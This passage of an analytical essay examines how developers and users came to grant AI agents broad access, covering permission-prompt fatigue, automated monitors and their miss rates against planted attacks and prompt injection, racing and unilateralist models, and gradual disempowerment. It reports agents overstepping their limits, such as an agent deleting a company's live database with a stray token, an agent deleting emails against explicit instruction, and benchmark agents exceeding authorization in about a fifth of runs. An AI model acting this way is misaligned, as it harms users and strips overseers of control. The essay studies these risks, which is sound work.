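| Third-party plugins | 23 March 2023 | 12 May 2023 | 7 weeks |
| Running code | 23 March 2023 | 6 July 2023 | 15 weeks |
| Controlling a computer | October 2024 (Anthropic) | July 2025 (ChatGPT agent) | 9 months |
| Personal agent | 29 September 2026 (Dots) | 2 December 2026 | 9 weeks |
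| Paying for purchases | 13 November 2026 (Wallet) | 2 December 2026 (US only) | 19 days |

The table doesn't establish a steady acceleration, because the period for WebGPT starts with a research paper, while the period for Dots starts with a finished product that OpenAI had presumably tested in private for some time. The table also doesn't cover OpenClaw, which anyone could download from the start. Still, once OpenAI had a product, the public trial lasted weeks, and the trial for payments lasted less than three weeks.

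OpenAI mostly cited cost as its reason for holding Dots back. Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the feature needed a lot of computing power, and that a limited rollout would also teach OpenAI and its users how people use it. Forlini reports that OpenAI widened the release when its models had become cheaper to run. OpenAI may well have done safety work in the meantime, but it attributed the wider release to efficiency.

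### Tegmark's four rules

In April 2023, a month after the plugins launch, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that people were treating superintelligence like the asteroid in the film *Don't Look Up*. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, offered a "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI:

- Don't teach it to code, because that makes it easier for AI to improve itself.
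- Don't connect it to the internet, and let it learn only the minimum it needs to help people.
- Don't give it a public API, an interface through which other people's programs can use the model, because criminals will use it too.
- Don't start an arms race, because everyone will put speed ahead of safety.

He wrote that the industry had violated all four. He was plainly right about the first three, and two of the violations were old. OpenAI had opened a public API for GPT-3 in 2020 and released Codex, a model for writing code, in 2021. Developers broke the internet rule in two stages. They trained their models on enormous amounts of web text, including writing about manipulation and power, long before they gave one a browser. Takei went through the list for a general audience in *Four Don't Dos That We Already Did With AI* and named Shopify, Snapchat and Duolingo among the companies that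 had already built ChatGPT's technology into their products.

The fourth is harder to score because no single company can keep it. By then, Google had released Bard and Baidu had released Ernie in response to ChatGPT. By 2026, OpenAI, Meta and the startup Instinct were competing over personal agents. This is certainly a commercial race, and competition probably explains some of the access developers have given AI systems.

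Tegmark called these rules "conventional past wisdom" but named no company that had adopted them. Even the writers who worried most about AI did not share one view. Chalmers wanted to keep information about people away from an AI, Vinge doubted that confinement could work at all, and the safety researchers who argued over WebGPT disagreed about whether keeping a model offline was worth the trouble. The rules are best understood as what some writers hoped for and expected, so a developer who ignored them was not breaking a promise.

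This answers one criticism of the developers, but it doesn't support the argument that nobody would be dumb enough to give AI dangerous capabilities. The argument was that nobody needed a formal agreement, because the danger would be obvious and sensible people would hold back on their own. Developers did all four of these things. The best reply is that Tegmark's list was about *powerful* AI, and that GPT-4 was not powerful in the relevant sense.

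### The case for going step by step

Anthropic made the most persuasive version of that reply when it released computer use. It argued that the skill mainly lets a model apply abilities it already has. The model it released was still at Level 2 on Anthropic's AI Safety Level scale, on which higher levels require stronger safeguards. Future models might need Level 3 or 4 because they posed catastrophic risks, and computer use could make those risks worse. Anthropic therefore thought it better to introduce the skill early and deal with the problems "before the stakes are too high" than to add it later to a much more dangerous model.

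This is a good argument. Vinge's prisoner thought a million times faster than his masters, whereas Claude in 2024 could not reliably drag a window across a screen. If models were going to operate computers eventually, it was surely better to discover prompt injection with a model that weak. Developers also did much of what Pinker said any sane designer would do. They tested their systems, found faults, added restrictions and started with small groups of users. None of them gave an AI control of the universe, and they have withheld some models from the public.

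The argument gives developers a reason to begin early, but it is much less clear about what they should do once the models become dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its Level 3 protections, which its policy requires when a model reaches a danger threshold or when the company cannot yet show that the model is well below one. Anthropic responded with stronger security and measures against misuse, but it kept computer use and later extended it to Claude Code. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High capability" in biology and chemistry on the day it gave the agent a terminal and a browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says that this was a precaution and that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

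Those thresholds mostly concern people misusing a model to make weapons, so crossing one does not make a system the scheming superintelligence of the old warnings. But by 2025, developers were widening the access of models that they could no longer confidently call safe without extra protection. Dots went further by launching on GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI had released earlier the same month. In 2024, a new kind of access went to a clumsy model, but by 2026 the newest models were getting a browser, a computer and a user's accounts within weeks of their release. Lessons from the early systems now have to hold for far more capable ones.

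## How carefully do users decide what an agent may do?

Developers have justified much of this new access by saying that users stay in control, mainly through permission prompts. Most evidence about how users exercise that control comes from programmers, because they have worked with agents longer than most people.

In *I Think AI Would Kill my Wife*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2023) recalled joking about letting ChatGPT look after a company's servers. It was a joke because "clearly you would not want to just give ChatGPT access to your shell", the program that carries out typed commands on a computer. He guessed that if a database ran out of disk space, ChatGPT would probably respond by deleting data at random.

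By June 2025 Ronacher was routinely giving an agent access to his shell. In *Agentic Coding Recommendations* he explained that he ran Claude Code with every permission check disabled, using a shortcut he had named claude-yolo, and granted that "you can call that irresponsible". He suggested running the agent in a Docker container, a kind of sandbox, but added that it worked surprisingly well without one if you could watch it a bit. Half a year later, in *Pi*, Ronacher (2026) praised a small agent built on the idea that language models are good at writing and running code, "so embrace this". OpenClaw uses the same agent, and he thought OpenClaw's approach was going to be the future in one way or another.

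Enormous improvements in the models partly explain Ronacher's apparent inconsistency. In 2023 he expected ChatGPT to fail at the job, and by 2025 Claude was good at it. But in 2023 he also worried that nobody controlled neural networks well enough to ensure they did no harm, and better models don't obviously resolve that worry.

### What the approval rate can tell us

Claude Code originally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file, unless the user had told it not to ask. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March, reports that users approved 93 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent by August.

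The approval rate by itself is weak evidence of carelessness. If two prompts in every thousand are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8 per cent of all prompts, and somebody who never reads anything would approve 100 per cent. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents to them, against 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This suggests that people do read some of what they approve, but it doesn't prove that they skip the rest, since a user can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety.

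A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62 per cent of users have at some point either bypassed the checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. As of June 2026, about half of command-line users had written their own rule to let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules allow any command. Many more allow anything that runs in Python or Node, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent, because an agent that may run any Python program can write one that runs any command.

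A user who turns off the prompts inside a good sandbox may be better protected than one who answers them all, and the 25 per cent probably includes people who do that. Others turn the prompts off because they are tired of answering them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information. A request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it approves whatever is in the script.

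Software designers knew about this problem long before agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2012 showing that few people attend to, or understand, the permission screens shown when they install an app. An earlier study found that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. Anyone who designed a safeguard around permission prompts could have expected it to become less effective as users got used to them.

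### The planted command

To test whether people were reading permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

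Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second model reviews each action and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after answering 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

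Here is what those rates would mean for 100 dangerous commands:

| Reviewer | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| A person early in a session | 17 | 83 |
| A person, averaged over all sessions | 14 | 86 |
| A person after 50 or more prompts | 5 | 95 |
| The automated check | 89 | 11 |
| The automated check and a person together | 90 | 10 |

The last row follows from two other numbers Anthropic gives. The automated check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked six that the check had let through. Adding a human reviewer to the automated check would therefore have stopped only six more commands out of 1,053.

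There are good reasons to doubt that 13.6 per cent is the rate at which people protect their own computers. A tester working in someone else's environment has nothing to lose, and may reasonably assume that the study's organisers have made sure nothing can go wrong. Anthropic was also testing its own product to support making it the default, and it says that business users of auto mode produce about 25 per cent more finished code changes. Catching dangerous commands is also only half of a reviewer's job, since a check that refused everything would catch them all but block the safe ones too.

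People look more careful in a browser game where players approve or deny an AI agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays and found that the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. Players missed fewer than 12 per cent of the most obviously destructive commands. But they knew they were looking for threats, and some of those who caught every threat did so partly by blocking nearly everything. Threats also made up about a third of what players saw, whereas Wauters notes that they are rare in ordinary work.

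The commands and the people differed, so the two results can't be compared exactly. Still, a gap this wide suggests that most of Anthropic's testers could have recognised the dangerous command if they had been looking for one. If so, training people better would help less than asking them fewer questions.

Anthropic also reviewed sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was rated at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4 per cent did. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing quite different jobs.

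### Handing the decision to a second model

Anthropic responded by making an automatic check, rather than the user's approval, the default for many users. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and small-team plans started in this "auto mode" unless the user had chosen otherwise, and in October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

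Judging by the experiment, this is an improvement. Willison observed that auto mode still wouldn't have prevented the action in 11 per cent of cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, also tested the check by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic had strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to get through, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

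In a third test, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even with the checks bypassed, only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models. The result is therefore less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves and there was very little left for auto mode to stop.

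The check does catch real mistakes. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, which are groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. No human had spotted the mistake, and it is doubtful that a human reviewing the fiftieth prompt of the day would have.

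For many users, a model now approves most of an agent's actions, whereas the old reply to worries about agents was that a person approves each one. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, finds that they often offer an automated reviewer as the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users may have little or no control over it. Claude Code users can switch back to manual approval, but the experiment suggests that this would usually make things worse.

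### Less approval, more interruption

A person can supervise an agent without approving every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) suggests that experienced users do something like this. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's API.

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in.

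That is probably partly true. Someone who approves each action before it runs rarely needs to interrupt, so interruptions should rise as this kind of approval falls. Anthropic's staff also had a reason to relax. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

However, the interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. Anthropic found that the most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users can interrupt for these reasons because they want the work done properly, without checking whether any command is dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more often simply because they take on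 harder tasks. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

Anthropic describes the rise in automatic approval as a steady build-up of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may instead reflect "habit, fatigue, or a need to keep moving". These explanations are hard to tell apart from usage data, because an approval looks the same whether the user is trusting or tired.

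Users also have to be present to interrupt an agent. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In June 2026, Ronacher (2026) wrote in *The Coming Loop* that he had no doubt this would lead to programs that automatically hand an agent one task after another and determine when the work is finished. He resented that future and wasn't sure what his own role in such a system would be.

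Anthropic's study is most reassuring about what agents were doing. About 80 per cent of the actions that agents took through the company's API came from agents with some kind of safeguard, 73 per cent seemed to have a human involved, and only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible. Claude classified the actions and tended to see human involvement where there was none, so the 73 per cent is an upper limit. Even so, most people were using agents for work in which a mistake would waste an afternoon. Human involvement was lower for the most complex work (67 per cent of actions) than for the simplest (87 per cent).

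### When the agent had more access than anyone intended

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it used an API token, which works like a password for programs, that it found in a file unrelated to the task. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to erase the backups too. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of them.

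Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, and by his account had no idea that it could also delete data. Railway, which hosted the database, mostly agreed about how this happened. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, but that "the path of least resistance" produced one with more access than the work required. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, which Crane confirmed the following Monday. Customers now have 48 hours to undo deletions made through Railway's API.

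The argument that nobody would be dumb enough depends on people considering whether to give an AI some dangerous power, and declining. Nobody at PocketOS ever considered it. They gave an agent access to a folder containing a token that let it reach everything. A permission prompt might have saved them, but only if somebody had read it closely. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, and didn't show that a business depended on it.

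Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and she had thought about what her own OpenClaw agent should be allowed to do. In February 2026 she asked it to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 of them anyway, according to TechBriefly (2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

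Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks before using it on her real one, where it lost her original instruction. Yue called it a "rookie mistake". That seems harsh, because she tested the system first, as Pinker expected sane people to do. The test inbox never produced the conditions in which the agent would lose the instruction.

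Other users have knowingly taken the risk. The programmer Steve Yegge, whom Willison (2025) quotes, gave an agent access to his live systems on Google's cloud, and it wiped a database password and locked his network. Yegge called running agents with permission checks disabled "dangerous and stupid", and said he hadn't given one direct access to his bank account yet. A year later, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Sottiaux said the deletions happened most often when people had enabled full access without a sandbox or automated review.

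These are a few stories out of many millions of sessions, and people tell them because something went wrong, so they are better evidence of how access spreads than of how often it does harm. None was a catastrophe, and PocketOS got its data back.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

A user's decision about what an agent may do matters only if the agent keeps to it. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed their instructions, using 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which an agent had done so. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but along the way posts the user's private code on the forum under the user's name.

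The researchers ran every task on four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort. They also used three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent), for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents did something the user hadn't authorised in 19.2 per cent of runs, and the rate for each combination of model, effort and harness ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 at high).

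Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They built the tasks from cases where agents had already overstepped, and deliberately left the forbidden action possible, so the rate in everyday use is presumably lower. On the other hand, they counted only the oversteps they had specified in advance, and their tasks were short.

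In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5 per cent of runs under the ordinary pressures of the job, and in 17.6 per cent when an attacker had planted instructions for them. This may be because developers have worked hard to prevent prompt injection. A user who worries only about hackers would overlook the larger risk, at least in these tasks.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the others. The difference held for every model and harness, though asking may not have caused it, because the researchers didn't assign agents to ask or not to ask. Asking more often may also work less well with human users. The user in this experiment was another AI model, which didn't get tired and had instructions to refuse any unauthorised action that an agent proposed. Human users approve 97 per cent of Claude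 Code's requests, and they seem to read less carefully the more often it asks.

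## Why do careful people grant access they once ruled out?

Tired users granted some of the access that agents now have, but Ronacher and Yue had both thought about the risks. OpenAI had too, and in 2023 it published its reasons for keeping ChatGPT's code interpreter off the internet. Writers on technology, some of them working long before AI agents existed, have proposed several ways sensible people could come to grant access they once refused.

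### Many deciders

Suppose 50 companies, governments and open-source projects each have an independent 2 per cent chance of giving AI systems some dangerous kind of access. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. If they face the same choice every year, the chance reaches 95 per cent within three years.

These figures depend heavily on the deciders being independent:

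| How the 50 decide | Chance that at least one grants access |
|---|---|
| Independently, 2% each | 64% |
| Independently, 1% each | 39% |
| 45 follow a shared rule (0.1% each), 5 don't (2% each) | 14% |
| Their caution rises and falls together | 46% |
| They all decide as one | 2% |

In the fourth row, each decider has a 1 per cent chance of giving way in nine years out of ten. In the tenth year, perhaps because competition is fierce, each has an 11 per cent chance. The average is still 2 per cent. When their caution rises and falls together, it is less likely that anyone gives way, but in a bad year the expected number who do is five or six. The shared rule reduces the risk much more than asking everyone to be twice as careful, and most of the remaining risk comes from the five who ignore it.

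The calculation matters only if one grant of access is enough to cause a catastrophe, and often it isn't. A company that gives a careless agent access to its customers' email endangers those customers. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is closer to a single catastrophic grant, because one release makes the model available to everyone and nobody can take it back.

The 2 per cent need not stand for greed or stupidity. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who can each launch an initiative that affects everyone, and who all want only the common good. If each acts on their own judgement, the initiative will go ahead more often than it should, because people make errors in both directions when they estimate its value, and the one who acts is likely to be the one who overestimated it most.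 Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may well be the bidder who overvalued the item.

For example, suppose an initiative would do one unit of harm, and each person's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. One person would wrongly think it beneficial 16 per cent of the time. Among five people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58 per cent, and among ten it is 82 per cent. The dispute over WebGPT was similar in that both sides cared about safety, but only the team that built it had to be convinced.

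Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people give weight to the judgement of others who could have acted and didn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, as they concede, history does not clearly support this principle. Many people who acted alone against the general opinion turned out to be right. That is fair for most science and politics, where others can usually undo one person's mistake, but it is less reassuring for open weights. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects, more technically, that people who know about the curse can correct for it by acting only when the case looks much better than even. They can, though this requires a developer to treat its rivals' restraint as evidence that its own judgement is wrong, and developers who think of themselves as the careful ones often reason the opposite way.

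### Competition

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

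A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Take the simplest case, in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so that all of them choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth es, so the team gains esδ/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it δ/n. The gain and the loss balance when

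s = μ/(ne),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises it to 80 per cent. No team wants a disaster, and every team would be better off if all of them were careful. If enmity among the five teams fell to 0.2, all of them would choose full safety. They would also do so if μ rose to 5, because a team's skill would then matter much more than skimping on safety.

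*Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, a result its abstract calls surprising. When each team learns its own capability but not its rivals', the risk in the example rises from 50 to 67 per cent for two teams, and from 80 to 83 per cent for five. A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning unless it cuts corners, and stronger teams then have to cut some too. If all capabilities are public and e is 1, the leader can maintain exactly as much safety as its lead over the second team. This counts against the common idea that openness between rivals must make them safer, although the model leaves out inspections and treaties, which openness would make easier.

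Some people now recommend acting much like that leader. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) criticises a strategy that Scott Alexander wants to keep open. Under this "plan C", the good AI companies go as fast as they can, build a dangerous system well before everyone else, and use their lead to make it safer. They release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies beat them. Buterin says this is in practice the same as the openly nationalistic case for racing, since both assume that "we are the good guys". The plan could still be the best available if careless rivals are close behind. But it makes the release date depend on the least careful serious competitor, and every company that adopts it gives the others another reason to hurry.

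A reader commenting on *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams may need a good deal of safety for their AI to work in the real world. That seems right for faults that customers notice. Customers don't want an agent that deletes databases, so competition gives Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to prevent that. It gives them much less reason to look for faults that stay hidden until a system has more power.

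The model also assumes a single winner and no negotiations, whereas real companies can talk to each other. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly backed calls for greater caution in 2026, so enmity is evidently below its maximum. However, ABC News reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) that calls for a coordinated slowdown divided the industry in September.

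### Private gains and shared risks

A developer with no close rival may still go ahead with a risky system, because it receives most of the benefit and bears little of the possible harm. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, discusses this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He argues that there will be strong incentives to build powerful agents, and that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are "still superficially attractive to deploy".

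Carlsmith treats deployment as a decision that depends on what people believe about a system and on the harms and benefits they care about. People may deploy a misaligned system because it has fooled them. They may also suspect something is wrong with it and decide the risk is worth taking. The second possibility is the stronger objection to the argument that nobody would be dumb enough to deploy such a system.

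A hypothetical company expects to earn $10 billion from an agent, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent will cause a disaster costing the world $100 trillion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, say $500 billion, so its expected loss is $5 billion and deploying the agent looks profitable. The world's expected loss is $1 trillion. The earnings also begin at once, while the disaster would probably never happen, so managers who take the gamble will usually look wise.

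This resembles pollution, except that an executive who causes human extinction dies with everyone else, while an oil executive could expect to live comfortably on a warmer planet. Pinker could reasonably say that self-preservation ought to be enough, and it might be if the executive took the danger seriously and thought that refusing would prevent it. But if somebody else is going to deploy a similar system next year, refusing gives up the profit and makes the world hardly any safer.

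People who build these systems do talk this way. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a large AI laboratory who expected an AI to rule humanity permanently. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", but he thought nobody could stop superintelligence now, and he feared most that everyone might die. This is one anonymous conversation, but Castro also cites an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether some internal models could ever be safe to release. These people were still working at the labs even though they had noticed the danger.

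A company also rarely gets a clear estimate like 1 per cent. OpenAI, for example, could neither show nor rule out that ChatGPT agent was dangerous in biology. A company that stands to profit from a release can easily decide that such uncertainty permits it, and may sincerely believe so.

### Normalisation of deviance

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of its booster rockets had leaked hot gas past the O-rings, the rubber seals meant to hold it in. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later studied how NASA came to launch a shuttle with a fault its engineers had known about for years.

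The original standard was that hot gas should not damage the shuttle's O-rings at all. When engineers found damage after a flight, they officially acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. The next time, they compared the new damage with what they had accepted before rather than with the original standard. Each change was small, but between 1977 and 1986 a conservative standard became a very risky one, though nobody had proposed that. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

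Geraghty stresses in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* that normalisation of deviance need not involve breaking rules or meaning any harm. People at NASA had great faith in the backup O-ring. The shuttle launched on a morning close to freezing. In the discussions beforehand, "a no-go below 53°F" had turned into a statement that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness".

Security writers have long seen the same habit in their own field. Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* quotes an account of how people inside an organisation get used to a practice that outsiders can still see is wrong. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on his blog Embrace The Red. He argues that a language model's output is untrustworthy, so other software has to check the model's actions before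 they take effect. Companies skip those checks, nothing terrible happens, and skipping them becomes normal. Willison (2025) had a similar worry about prompt injection, and asked "is anyone going to care?" if there is no headline-grabbing case of real economic harm.

ChatGPT's web browser fits this pattern quite well. Between 2023 and 2026 it went from fetching pages to logging in with saved passwords. Each version added a little to the one before, but the 2026 version goes far beyond what OpenAI thought prudent at the start. OpenAI warned about prompt injection throughout. Users have also become more permissive, and now approve nearly every request Claude Code makes. OpenAI also missed warning signs before hundreds of its test agents went rogue in July 2026.

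The trouble with this diagnosis is that relaxing a rule after good experience is also how people learn. Victorian Britain made somebody walk in front of every road locomotive, and nobody thinks dropping that rule was deviance. After a disaster, the relaxed rule looks like the cause, but many other relaxed rules never led to one.

Good experience with a system may not have tested the danger in question. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 missions without losing a crew. Even if each flight had carried a one-in-ten risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 8 per cent, and none of those launches had taken place in weather as cold as on the day of the disaster. AI agents have a much longer record. Millions of sessions without a catastrophe show that ordinary use of today's agents very rarely causes one, but they are much weaker evidence about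 the risk from a determined attacker or next year's model.

Developers have also improved their defences, as Trajectory Labs' very low rates of successful prompt injection show, whereas NASA kept flying with the same faulty joint. The comparison with Challenger is therefore partial, and works best for safeguards that developers dropped without an equally strong replacement.

### Drift into dependence

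In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. It quoted a passage Joy had found in a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He didn't learn until he turned the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

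Kaczynski considered the objection that humanity would "never be foolish enough to hand over all the power to the machines" more than twenty years before Pinker made the same argument in an essay. He replied that people wouldn't have to hand over power, and the machines wouldn't have to seize it. People would let machines make one decision after another because the machines made better decisions. Society would eventually become too complicated for humans to make the decisions needed to keep it running. By then people would depend on the machines so completely that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

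This reply is also a problem for LeCun's appeal to the off switch. In Kaczynski's story the switch still works, but people depend on the machines too much to use it.

Altman has publicly expressed a very similar worry. The Washington Times (2025) reports that he described three "scary categories" of AI risk at a Federal Reserve event that July. The first two were a person misusing AI and an AI taking over, and he said people were working to prevent both. He gave no such reassurance about the third, in which society relies on systems it can't understand and drifts in a strange direction "without a drop of malevolence from anyone".

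*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) develops the idea into a theory of how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. People influence these systems partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need them. A government that depends on its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI does more of that work, the reason weakens, even if every replacement made sense at the time. People then have less power to reverse the process when they come to dislike it.

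No AI has to escape or deceive anyone for this to happen, so sandboxes and permission prompts would not prevent it. But dependence alone doesn't take control away from people. Rich countries couldn't survive long without electricity, yet they still decide how to generate it and what to charge for it. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues also requires that AI replace the people who would otherwise be in control. That is plausible for systems that can do nearly all human work, but much less so for today's agents. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether society was still organised around human flourishing before AI arrived. If it wasn't, AI would be speeding up a decline that already had other causes.

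AI companies may be the best place to look for early dependence. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Anthropic's engineers could presumably go back to writing it by hand, but they would fall behind any rival that kept using AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee known online as roon, who thinks organisations of all kinds converge on bringing AI about faster and "giving more of oneself to it".

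Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the industry has largely accepted that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He calls this the "silent consensus" and says people share it because they feel the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). That feeling could help bring the outcome about, since few people will make sacrifices to prevent something they consider certain.

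### Handing over decisions on purpose

On 25 November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Supporters argue that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so is irrational and perhaps unethical. They make the same argument about self-driving cars, saying that if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people who insist on driving will cause avoidable deaths.

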